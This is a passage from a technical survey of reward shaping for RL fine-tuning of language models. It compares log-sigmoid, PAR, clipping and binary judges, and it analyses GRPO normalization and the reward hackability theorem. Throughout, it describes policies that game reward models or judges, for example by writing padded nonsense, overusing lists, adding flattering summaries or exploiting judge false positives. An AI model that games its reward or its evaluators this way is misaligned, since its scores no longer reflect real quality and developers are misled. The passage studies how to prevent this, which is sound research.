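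By 2024 researchers were clipping rewards to prevent reward hacking. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) studied process rewards, which score each step of a solution as well as the final answer. With these rewards, policies of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters learned to write nonsense or add needless steps. If every step can earn a positive reward, a longer solution can earn more without being better. The paper's remedy is to clip the step rewards and add a second mechanism, Delta, which bounds the training objective.

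### The log-probability of being good

Two papers have since derived smooth limits from the way reward models learn. Both start from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a pair of scores into the probability that answer $a$ beats answer $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, ask which function of the score a policy should maximize. Any increasing function preserves the ranking, so the ranking alone can't settle the question. They begin with the aim of training instead. Let $G=1$ mean that an answer is good. The ideal policy would write what the starting policy $\pi_0$ writes, but with more weight on answers that are likely to be good:

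$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, p(G=1 \mid x,y)^{1/\gamma}$$

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength $\gamma$ and a reward $u$ has a known optimum, $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{u(x,y)/\gamma}$. The two expressions agree if $u = \log p(G=1 \mid x,y)$. It remains to define "good", and Wang and colleagues count an answer as good if it would beat a chosen reference answer. Bradley–Terry then gives the probability, and the reward is

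$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Subtracting the reference score is essential because adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores on a prompt leaves its predicted preferences unchanged. An uncentred score of 3 might therefore be excellent on one prompt and poor on another.

The formula implies diminishing returns. If one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, a person would hardly notice the difference, but their scores are 2.3 points apart. With $\gamma = 1$, training on the raw score would multiply the policy's odds of choosing the second answer over the first by about ten. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.01.

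### The probability of winning

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave out the logarithm. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples $M$ reference answers from the starting policy and averages the probabilities of beating them:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big)$$

The result always lies between 0 and 1, and one can read it as the reward model's predicted win rate against the starting policy. The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. The table compares the two at different distances from a single reference. Each slope is the rate at which the reward rises with a small increase in the raw score, which itself has a slope of 1.

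| Score minus reference | Sigmoid: value | Sigmoid: slope | Log-sigmoid: value | Log-sigmoid: slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.045 | −3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | −1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | −0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | −0.05 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | −0.007 | 0.007 |

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid flatten out in almost the same way well above the reference. Below it, the log-sigmoid approaches a straight line and rewards improvement nearly as much as the raw score does, while the sigmoid flattens out again, so improving a terrible answer earns little extra reward. This explains why the two papers choose different references. Wang and colleagues recommend a high reference, the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores on the prompt. PAR uses typical answers from the starting policy, so that training begins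 with scores near the reference, where the sigmoid is steepest.

The log-sigmoid also suits tasks with several goals. If being helpful and being harmless are independent judgements, the sum of the two log-probabilities is the log-probability of being both. Wang and colleagues compare an answer that beats its references 90% of the time on each goal with one that does so 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The two answers have the same total raw score, because the second answer's extreme score on one goal offsets its low score on the other. With the log-sigmoid, the balanced answer scores higher, because its probability of meeting both goals is 1.8 times as high.

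### First tests of the log-sigmoid

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They used a 220-million-parameter reward model for each goal and repeated the training with a range of KL penalties. A larger reward model and a prompted PaLM 2, neither of which was used in training, then compared the results with the starting model. In both comparisons, the transformed reward did better at every distance from the starting policy.

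Comparing policies at equal KL distance is a strength of this design, because any bounded reward makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. Without that control, a reward can look better only because its policy stayed closer to the starting model. However, the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones and may share some of their biases.

The transformation also substantially reduced the policies' reliance on two known tricks. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores overused lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores kept telling people to consult a therapist or a lawyer. The answers also had fewer very high and very low scores, as the theory predicts. Of the transformation's two parts, centring alone made no difference, and the log-sigmoid alone did worse than the raw score.

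### PAR against seven other methods

In a broader comparison, Fu and colleagues tested PAR against the raw score and seven other treatments. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. Their reward model scored the preferred answer higher in about 70% of test pairs. DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers after one pass through the data. The win rate below is against the starting model, adjusted for length. MT-Bench scores conversations from 0 to 10.

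| Treatment | What it does | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | – | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| WARM | averages the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| ODIN | separates length from quality in the reward model | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Reg | regularizes the reward model's training | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
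| Meanstd | subtracts the running mean, divides by the running standard deviation | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clip | caps scores one running standard deviation from the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Minmax | rescales linearly using the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Log-sigmoid | as in Wang and colleagues | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| PAR | averages the sigmoid over ten references | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

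Training on the raw score ruined the policy. Asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it wrote of "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "celestial gardens". Clipping the reward did no better, probably because the limits follow the running mean, so the cap rises as the policy's scores rise. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues imposed fixed ceilings, such as 5 points, and found that lower ceilings reduced reward hacking.

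Minmax came within four points of PAR, although it rescales rewards linearly and so doesn't squash high scores more than low ones. This suggests that much of PAR's benefit comes from shrinking the whole reward relative to the KL penalty. Raising that penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate in the ceiling test, but the benchmark comparison has no raw-score run with a stronger penalty. Over a second pass through the data, the win rates of Minmax and WARM fell while PAR's held up, which is better evidence that squashing high scores itself matters.

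The poor result for the log-sigmoid conflicts with Wang and colleagues' findings. The reason may be that the log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so a few terrible answers can still produce very large negative rewards. But the two papers used different models and data, and Fu and colleagues used a single, weak KL penalty of 0.005 for this comparison.

Training curves were similar with anywhere from one to ten reference answers, but a sigmoid without any reference did much worse. The shape of the squashing function also mattered. One that rose slowly at first and then saturated abruptly gave low win rates early in training and led to reward hacking later.

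### Where the score stops meaning anything

Fu and colleagues also checked whether the reward model's predicted win rates matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts. The two matched roughly up to a predicted win rate of 0.8, and the relationship weakened above that. This supports the premise that high scores are the unreliable ones, but the unreliability begins early, at a score just 1.4 points above the reference. The sigmoid's slope there is still 64% of its maximum. A policy that starts at 0.5 can gain at most another 0.5 in reward, and two-fifths of that gain lies above 0.8. PAR therefore continues to reward the policy for entering the unreliable region, and further increases stop being worthwhile only near the top of the range.

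That may be why PAR delays reward hacking more than it improves the policy. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it does little to improve the best checkpoint. PAR's main practical advantage is that the win rate stays high for longer, so a developer who doesn't know when to stop training is less likely to end up with a ruined policy.

### Other models and algorithms

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the raw score under PPO, A2C and GRPO. They used four base models, a set of helpful dialogues and a different judge, GPT-5-nano. Unlike GRPO, PPO and A2C have a *critic*, a network that predicts the baseline.

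| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Raw: hacking from about step 10,000. PAR: steady improvement | Raw: win rate falls to 0.40. PAR: about 0.74 | Both stable, with mild divergence late on |
| Gemma2-9B | Raw: hacking from step 1,500, then a win rate of zero. PAR: stable | Raw: falls from about 0.5 to zero. PAR: no collapse | Both show mild hacking late on |
| Llama3.1-8B | Raw: hacking, then collapse by about step 4,000. PAR: above 0.6 | Both stable | Raw: falls from 0.68 to 0.52. PAR: also falls, to about 0.62 |
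| Qwen3-4B-Base | Both improve gradually | Both stable, with little improvement | Raw: 0.84. PAR: 0.81 |

PAR prevented collapse in all four cases where the raw score led to it, but all four used a critic. Under GRPO, PAR made a clear difference only for Llama, where it slowed the hacking without stopping it. DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs without a reward score, reached about 0.74 on the same model.

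The win rates seem reasonably trustworthy. Two of the researchers judged 200 of the comparisons for Gemma2-2B under PPO. They preferred the PAR policy's answer in 70.0% and 71.5% of them, while GPT-5-nano preferred it in 68.5%. The researchers agreed with GPT-5-nano on about three comparisons in four, and with each other only slightly more often.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) is an independent test of capping that involves no training. It uses ARGS, which adds a reward model's score to the usual probabilities each time a language model chooses its next token. With Qwen3-8B and a low weight on the reward, uncapped scores did no harm. At higher weights, uncapped scores raised the average reward, but the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the comparison answers fell below 40%. Capping each token's reward at 2 prevented this drop. ARGS never divides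 by a group's standard deviation, so the cap keeps its full effect.

### What GRPO does to a squashed score

Suppose four answers score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference. The sigmoid turns these scores into 0.9933, 0.9975, 0.9991 and 0.9997. This leaves the policy almost nothing to gain from scoring higher, which is the purpose of the transformation. But GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, here only 0.0025, which stretches the gaps again, as it did in the all-good group.

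| Treatment | Score 5 | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, GRPO | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| Sigmoid, GRPO | −1.64 | +0.05 | +0.68 | +0.91 |
| Sigmoid, no division | −0.0041 | +0.0001 | +0.0017 | +0.0023 |
| Hard cap at 6, GRPO | −1.73 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| Hard cap at 5, GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the sigmoid, the advantage of the answer that scored 8 is only 0.23 higher than that of the answer that scored 7, down from 0.89. But training still pushes the policy strongly from the 5 towards the 8, even though the reward model predicts at least a 99% win rate for all four answers. If all four are equally good, the answer that scored 5 gets a lower advantage than it would have with raw scores.

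Even at higher scores, dividing by the standard deviation largely cancels the sigmoid's flattening of rewards. Far above the reference, the sigmoid is about $1 - e^{-z}$, so adding $c$ to every score multiplies both the gaps between rewards and their standard deviation by $e^{-c}$, and the division removes this factor. Scores of 10 to 13 would therefore produce nearly the same advantages as scores of 5 to 8. The sigmoid regains its intended effect only when the standard deviation is as small as $\eta$, the constant that prevents division by zero. With $\eta = 10^{-6}$, a common default, the advantages of answers scoring 10 to 13 shrink by about 6%, and those of answers scoring 15 to 18 shrink to a tenth. By then the policy is far outside the range in which the reward model's predictions are meaningful.

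*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has two answers, normalization keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. The advantages are therefore always +1 and −1, and no function that preserves the order of the rewards can change them. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reaches a similar result for pass/fail rewards multiplied by a factor that depends on the prompt. The factor scales the rewards and their standard deviation alike, so it cancels unless the algorithm skips dividing by the standard deviation.

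Small rewards can even become dominant. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines agents that GRPO trained with a small, bounded bonus added to the main reward. When the bonus accounted for most of the differences within a group, its size no longer mattered. Normalization stretched it into advantages of 5 to 9 in either direction. (Such values are possible because the algorithm pooled up to 200 steps into one group. In a group of eight answers, no advantage can exceed 2.65.)

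Fu and colleagues explain PAR's weak results under GRPO differently. They argue that large rewards make a critic's predictions unstable, a problem GRPO doesn't have because it has no critic. To support this, they prove that if every step's reward stays between −1 and 1, the variance of the total is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ here is the discount on later rewards. With their value of 0.999, the limit is one million, so the proof hardly explains the stability they observed. A simpler and better explanation is that a single final reward between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25. The raw-score runs did become unstable in the way they describe, with large critic errors, so the critic is probably part of the explanation.

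Cancellation would produce the same pattern too. In the PAR experiments, PPO also normalizes advantages, but over a whole batch and after subtracting the KL penalty from the reward. So when the sigmoid levels off, the penalty counts for more relative to the reward and restrains the policy. GRPO normalizes the squashed reward within each prompt, without the KL penalty. Dr. GRPO could separate the two explanations, because it has no critic but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If PAR helped under Dr. GRPO, that division would explain its weak effect under GRPO.

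Without the division, the sigmoid would concentrate training on prompts where the policy is still mediocre, as its supporters want. A group of answers scoring −1, 0, 1 and 2 relative to the reference would get pushes about a hundred times stronger than the group scoring 5 to 8. Li and colleagues' results make this combination look even more attractive, since dropping the division in their experiments made the policy's answers better and more varied.

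A developer who wants to keep the division needs ties, which only a hard cap provides. With a fixed cap at 6, the three best answers in the example get the same advantage, and with a cap at 5 the prompt drops out of training. The cap would have to be set relative to a reference answer, because raw scores mean different things on different prompts, and it would have to stay fixed, unlike the cap in the failed Clip runs. Even then, it would not correct bias among scores below the cap. The false ranking of the Wimbledon champions affected the whole range of scores, and in the hedging experiment clipping failed once the planted preference became strong enough.

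## The case that pass/fail rewards can still be climbed

A pass/fail judge gives every answer 1 or 0, so a more flattering version of a passing answer earns nothing extra. But training maximizes the average reward over all the answers the policy might write. For a binary reward, this average is the pass rate, which can rise gradually, for example from 61% to 62%. A third group of researchers therefore argues that a policy can climb a binary reward in small steps, and that some of these steps don't improve its answers.

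### Training on the pass rate

Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$, and let $r(x,y)$ be the verdict. The pass rate is the total probability of all passing answers:

$$p = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive the policy gradient from this quantity. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient is

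$$\nabla_\theta\, p = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that makes answer $y$ more likely. Averaged over all answers it comes to zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. This makes it possible to rewrite the gradient as a comparison:

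$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta \mid \text{pass}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta \mid \text{fail}\big]\Big)$$

An update therefore moves the policy towards whatever passing answers have and failing answers lack. The gold score does not appear in the formula.

Suppose the policy ends a share $s$ of its answers with a confident summary. The judge passes a share $a_1$ of the answers with a summary and a share $a_0$ of those without, so $p = s a_1 + (1-s)a_0$. If a single weight $z$ controls how often the summary appears, through $s = \sigma(z)$, then

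$$\frac{dp}{dz} = s(1-s)(a_1 - a_0)$$

If 65% of answers pass with a summary and 60% pass without one, training makes summaries more common, even if they add nothing or mislead the reader. How strongly it does so depends on how often the policy already writes summaries and how much they help it pass. Training can't reinforce a habit the policy never shows, and it may not reinforce one that helps only a little. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, mentions a planted trigger that fooled the judge only half of the time. The policy did not learn to exploit it because the advantage was too small.

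### Sampled verdicts and fixed cuts

How much of a small score difference survives in the pass rate depends on how the judge reaches its verdict.

A language model judge that samples its reply to "Is this answer acceptable?" may pass an answer once and fail it the next time. If a pass gives a reward of 1 and a fail gives 0, and the judge passes answer $y$ with probability $j(y)$, then the expected reward for $y$ is $j(y)$. Training on these verdicts therefore has the same objective as training on $j(y)$, a fine-grained score. If a plain answer passes 70% of the time and a flattering one 75%, the flattering answer gets 0.05 more reward on average.

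So the binary format preserves fine differences between answers and only adds noise, with a variance of $j(1-j)$. The noise slows learning but doesn't change its direction. GRPO's normalization doesn't remove these differences either. Given the other verdicts in the group, an answer's advantage can take only two values, one for a pass and one for a fail, so its expected advantage rises linearly with $j(y)$.

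Sampling also breaks some of the ties that protected the all-good group. If the judge passes each of eight equally good answers with 95% probability, about a third of such groups will contain at least one failure, and a lone failure gets an advantage of −2.65.

This noise is harmless in the long run if the chance of passing depends only on whether the answer is right. Suppose the judge passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If $r^*$ is the correct verdict (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), the expected reward is $0.2 + 0.7\,r^*$. Subtracting the group mean removes the 0.2, and the 0.7 only weakens the signal. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO under this kind of error. In its model, the policy keeps improving, though more slowly, as long as the judge passes right answers more often than wrong ones. If the judge passes wrong answers more often,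 the policy gets worse.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) object that judges used in practice tend to make systematic errors, and that a policy can learn to trigger these errors, so the judge's false-positive rate can rise during training.

If the judge always gives the same answer the same score, a fixed cut works differently. Answers on the same side of the cut then truly tie, and a flattering line helps only when it lifts an answer over the cut, which is again 6. The table shows how often that happens if the line adds 0.2 points and the policy's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 (invented figures).

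| Policy's average score | Pass rate without the line | Pass rate with the line | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 |
| 8 | 97.7% | 98.6% | 0.9 |

With raw scores, the line would earn 0.2 points in every row. With the cut, the incentive to use it is strongest when many answers score just below 6, and it nearly disappears once the policy's answers score well above 6. This supports Viswanathan and colleagues' argument for broad grades, at least for exploits too small to raise a worthless answer's score past the cut.

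Developers can make a judge that samples its verdicts act almost like a fixed cutoff by always using the more likely verdict. An answer with a 70% chance of passing and one with a 75% chance would then get the same reward.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Under a KL penalty of strength $b$, the best policy is the starting policy reweighted by $e^{r/b}$, as in the derivation of the log-sigmoid. With a binary reward, this factor is $e^{1/b}$ for every passing answer and 1 for every failing one. If the starting pass rate is $p$, the new one is

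$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/b}}{p\,e^{1/b} + 1 - p}$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $b = 0.5$, the factor is $e^2 \approx 7.39$, and the pass rate rises to $0.739/(0.739 + 0.9) \approx 0.45$. With a stronger penalty of $b = 1$ it rises only to 0.23, and with $b = 0.1$ it rises above 0.999. Dymetman (2026) derives the same formula in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* and points out that the effect of $b$ depends heavily on the starting model. Reaching a 90% pass rate requires $b \approx 0.23$ for a model that starts at 10% and $b \approx 0.45$ for one that starts at 50%.

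Because all passing answers have the same factor, it cancels when we compare two of them:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}$$

This is the real protection a binary reward offers. Suppose one in ten of the passing answers in the example is worthless and the judge passes it by mistake.

| Kind of answer | Before training | Best policy at $b = 0.5$ |
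|---|---|---|
| Correct, passes | 9% | 40.6% |
| Worthless, passes | 1% | 4.5% |
| Fails | 90% | 54.9% |

Worthless passing answers and correct ones both become 4.5 times as common, so the odds between them stay at 1 to 9. If a fine-grained score gave the worthless answer half a point more than the correct one, those odds would grow by a factor of $e^{0.5/0.5} \approx 2.7$ under the same penalty, and by more under a weaker one. This protection disappears if the judge samples its verdicts, because the factor for each answer is then $e^{j(y)/b}$.

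The calculation also shows that raising the pass rate can lower the gold score only if the answers the judge passes are worse on average than those it fails. Let $m_1$ be the average gold score of the passing answers and $m_0$ that of the failing ones. The odds within each class don't change, so neither do these averages. The best policy therefore has a gold score of $p^* m_1 + (1-p^*)m_0$, which falls as $p^*$ rises only if $m_1 < m_0$. This is a fairly strong defence of pass/fail rewards for a single prompt and an ideal policy.

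### Why real policies depart from it

Gradient training may not preserve the odds between two passing answers. Rad and colleagues model GRPO without a KL penalty, treating each recurring way of answering a prompt as an option with its own adjustable weight. An update raises a passing option's weight more if the policy already chooses it often, because common options appear in more samples. The most common passing option therefore eventually takes almost all the probability, even though the judge rewards every passing option equally.

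This can help if the exploit starts out rare. But correct answers can take many forms, and a trick that fools the judge may look the same every time. If the 9% probability of a correct answer in the example were split evenly among 30 different solutions, each would have a probability of 0.3%, and the worthless answer, at 1%, would start as the most common passing answer. By Rad and colleagues' equations, it would then come to dominate. This doesn't happen in their own model because the judge's errors are random and no wrong answer passes as often as a right one.

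A KL penalty counteracts this pressure, but *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that it does not remove the source, the objective of maximizing expected reward. Dymetman adds that even with a penalty, a real network may be unable to represent the best policy. He illustrates this with a toy model that writes strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. The judge passes a string if its first and last symbols match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible strings. The model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it has no direct way to match the first.

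The best policy would keep all nine passing strings in their original proportions. At $b = 0.2$, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by repeating the previous symbol. At $b = 0.1$, it puts 97% on 000 alone. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction for larger models, with no guarantee that it holds. If it does, training will keep the passing answers that are easiest to produce reliably, which may not be the best ones.

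Shared weights create another problem. The formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately, as if the policy could change its answers to one prompt without affecting any other. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, and training maximizes its average pass rate across them. If one weight controls how often the confident summary appears on all prompts, then

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_x[p(x)]}{dz} = s(1-s)\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[a_1(x) - a_0(x)\big]$$

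Suppose the summary raises the chance of passing from 20% to 80% on one prompt in twenty and makes no difference on the rest. The average gain is 3 percentage points, so training makes summaries more common on all prompts, including the nineteen where the judge scores answers with and without a summary equally. Summaries would still spread if they lowered the chance of passing on each of those nineteen prompts by 2 points, because the average gain would still be 1.1 points.

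Correct solutions to individual prompts don't accumulate in this way. Knowing who won at Wimbledon helps with few other questions, while a confident tone may help a little with thousands. A large model could eventually learn to add the summary only where it works, but the reward gives it no incentive to do so if the summary doesn't hurt the verdict elsewhere. Tricks can certainly carry across prompts. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with errors planted in a judge of arithmetic answers, each problem appeared only once, so the policy could exploit the judge only through habits that worked on new problems.

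### Pass rates under GRPO

If a share $q$ of the answers in a group pass, the standard deviation given earlier becomes $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. Leaving out $\eta$, a passing answer has the advantage

$$A_{\text{pass}} = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

and a failing one has $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. With the $G-1$ version of the standard deviation, a passing answer in a group of eight gets $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$.

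| Passing answers out of 8 | Advantage of a pass, dividing by 8 | Advantage of a pass, dividing by 7 | Advantage of a fail, dividing by 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | +1.73 | +1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | +1.00 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | +0.58 | +0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | +0.38 | +0.35 | −2.47 |

GRPO gives a passing answer its largest advantage when passes are rare. This is useful if the pass is a correct solution to a difficult problem, but on difficult problems a pass may well be a mistake by the judge. Suppose a policy solves a problem once in 100 attempts and the judge passes 5% of wrong answers. About 6% of all answers pass, and 83% of those are wrong. If the judge's errors are random, they favour no particular kind of wrong answer, and correct solutions still become more likely. But if the judge always passes the same kind of wrong answer, GRPO gives that kind the same large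 advantage as a correct solution.

Other algorithms also optimize the pass rate $p$. Davis and Recht show that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, maximizes $p$, while rejection sampling, which trains only on passing answers, approximately maximizes $\log p$. GRPO approximately maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. All three objectives increase with $p$, so on a single prompt they have the same optimum.

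The algorithms differ in how they weigh one prompt against another. Under GRPO, a small gain on a prompt with a 1% pass rate counts about five times as much as the same gain on a prompt with a 50% pass rate. Under the logarithmic objective, it counts 50 times as much. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this extra weight on rare successes as a property of the logarithmic objective. The same weight applies when a rare success comes from fooling the judge.

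Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out where repeated rounds of GRPO lead. In each round, the policy samples answers, the algorithm computes their advantages, and the policy moves to the optimum for those advantages under a KL penalty towards the original starting model. The gap between the advantages of a pass and a fail is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so this takes the place of the 1 in the exponent of the earlier formula. If the starting pass rate is $p_0$, the pass rate after round $n$ is

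$$p_n = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{1-p_0}{p_0}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{1}{b\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1}) + \varepsilon}}\right)}$$

where $\varepsilon$ does the same job as $\eta$. With $p_0 = 0.1$ and $b = 2$, the pass rate goes from 0.10 to 0.37, falls to 0.24 and then settles at about 0.26. This is a *fixed point*, a value that the next round leaves unchanged. The unnormalized reward would reach only 0.15 with the same penalty.

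At $b = 0.5$ the difference is much larger. With normalization, the pass rate rises to 0.99 in the first round and to almost exactly 1 in the second, compared with 0.45 for the unnormalized reward. Normalization divides the reward by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is never more than one half, so the reward counts at least twice as much relative to the KL penalty.

Mroueh proves that every fixed point lies above the starting pass rate, $p_0$. The exponential in the formula is always less than 1, so the pass rate after every round, and not only at the fixed point, is greater than $p_0$ whatever the previous round's pass rate was.

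The result leaves out GRPO's clipping step and assumes that the policy reaches the exact optimum in each round. There can be several fixed points, and Mroueh proves convergence only when the policy starts close to one of them and the KL penalty is strong enough.

As a check, Mroueh trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, using $b = 0.1$ and rewarding correct answers. Its average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. On some questions the rate rose quickly to 100%, on others it oscillated, and where it started at zero it barely moved. These patterns resemble the recursion's behavior. But at $b = 0.1$ the formula gives a fixed point near 100% for any question the model occasionally gets right, far above what this training run achieved, so it seems to predict the direction of training better than the

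size of the improvement. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors.

The proof applies to any binary reward, whether or not the reward is correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including false positives. In several experiments they survey, policies exploited false positives from pass/fail judges.

### When a simplified reward can mislead

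Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask more generally whether a simplified reward can ever be safe to optimize. They call a pair of rewards *hackable* if some change of policy raises the average of one and lowers the average of the other. A binary reward and a gold score are hackable if the pass rate can rise while the average gold score falls.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house. The true values of cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2, but the robot gets one point for each room. This simplification is safe because a set of rooms that earns more points than another is never worth less. If the kitchen were worth 3, the simplification would be unsafe, because the robot would get two points for cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are together worth 2.5, but only one point for cleaning the kitchen.

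In the safe version, the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, and any true reward, there is another non-constant reward that ranks the policies differently without reversing any preference. A coarse reward can therefore be unhackable on a finite set, though not every coarse reward is.

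Language models choose their answers at random, and training adjusts the probabilities continuously. Suppose there are three possible answers to a prompt: a useless one with a gold score of 0, an adequate one with 0.6 and an excellent one with 1. A cut passes the last two. If the policy always had to write the same answer, it would have three options, and switching between them could never raise the pass rate while lowering the gold score. Mixtures make this possible:

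| Policy | Pass rate | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent 90% of the time, useless 10% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Always adequate | 100% | 0.60 |

The second policy has a higher pass rate than the first, but its gold score is a third lower. Training on the pass rate alone would still favor the second policy.

This happens because an average reward is linear in the probabilities of the answers. The possible policies for three answers form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives the same answer. Policies with the same pass rate lie on straight lines parallel to the side between "adequate" and "excellent". Policies with the same gold score also lie on parallel straight lines, but at a different angle, because the gold score distinguishes "adequate" from "excellent". From any point inside the triangle, a policy can therefore move in a direction that raises the pass rate and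 lowers the gold score.

This conflict disappears only if both sets of lines have the same angle and rise in the same direction, or if one reward is constant and has no lines. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. Their abstract mentions only the constant case, since a proxy that ranks every policy correctly is hardly a simplification. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't remove the conflict, because such sets still leave room to move in every direction.

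For a single prompt, two non-constant rewards rank all policies the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. A pass/fail reward meets this condition when quality has exactly two levels and the cut falls between them, as in the case where Viswanathan and colleagues' midpoint cut was perfect. It can't meet the condition when quality has three or more levels. But a raw score with any bias generally fails too, as does a sigmoid of the gold score, because the sigmoid changes the relative sizes of the gaps between scores. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer fine grades to coarse ones.

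The proof also doesn't strictly cover language models, because it requires a set of policies that can vary in every direction. A model has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, so it can't produce every distribution over them. For infinite policy sets without this freedom, Skalse and colleagues give one example in which a simplification is safe and one in which it isn't. But a model can probably vary its mix of a few kinds of answer freely enough for the conflict in the table to arise.

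More importantly, the theorem establishes only that a harmful change exists, not how likely training is to find it or how much damage it would do. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the three-answer example, the damage is limited because every passing answer has a gold score of at least 0.6. A policy with a 95% pass rate therefore has an average gold score of at least 0.57, whichever passing answers it writes. If the judge also passed a single worthless answer, a policy that learned to write only that answer would have a perfect pass rate and an average gold score of zero.

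## The case for keeping fine grades

A reward can fail even when the policy doesn't exploit it, by giving the policy too little to learn from. A fourth group of researchers considers this the main drawback of coarse rewards. They argue that many of the differences a cutoff removes are real, and that a policy that rarely succeeds needs them most.

### How much a verdict can tell the policy

A pass/fail verdict carries at most 1 bit of information, and a grade out of ten carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits. A verdict carries the full bit only if passes and fails are equally likely. If the policy passes 1% of the time, the average information per verdict falls to 0.08 bits, because almost every verdict is a predictable fail.

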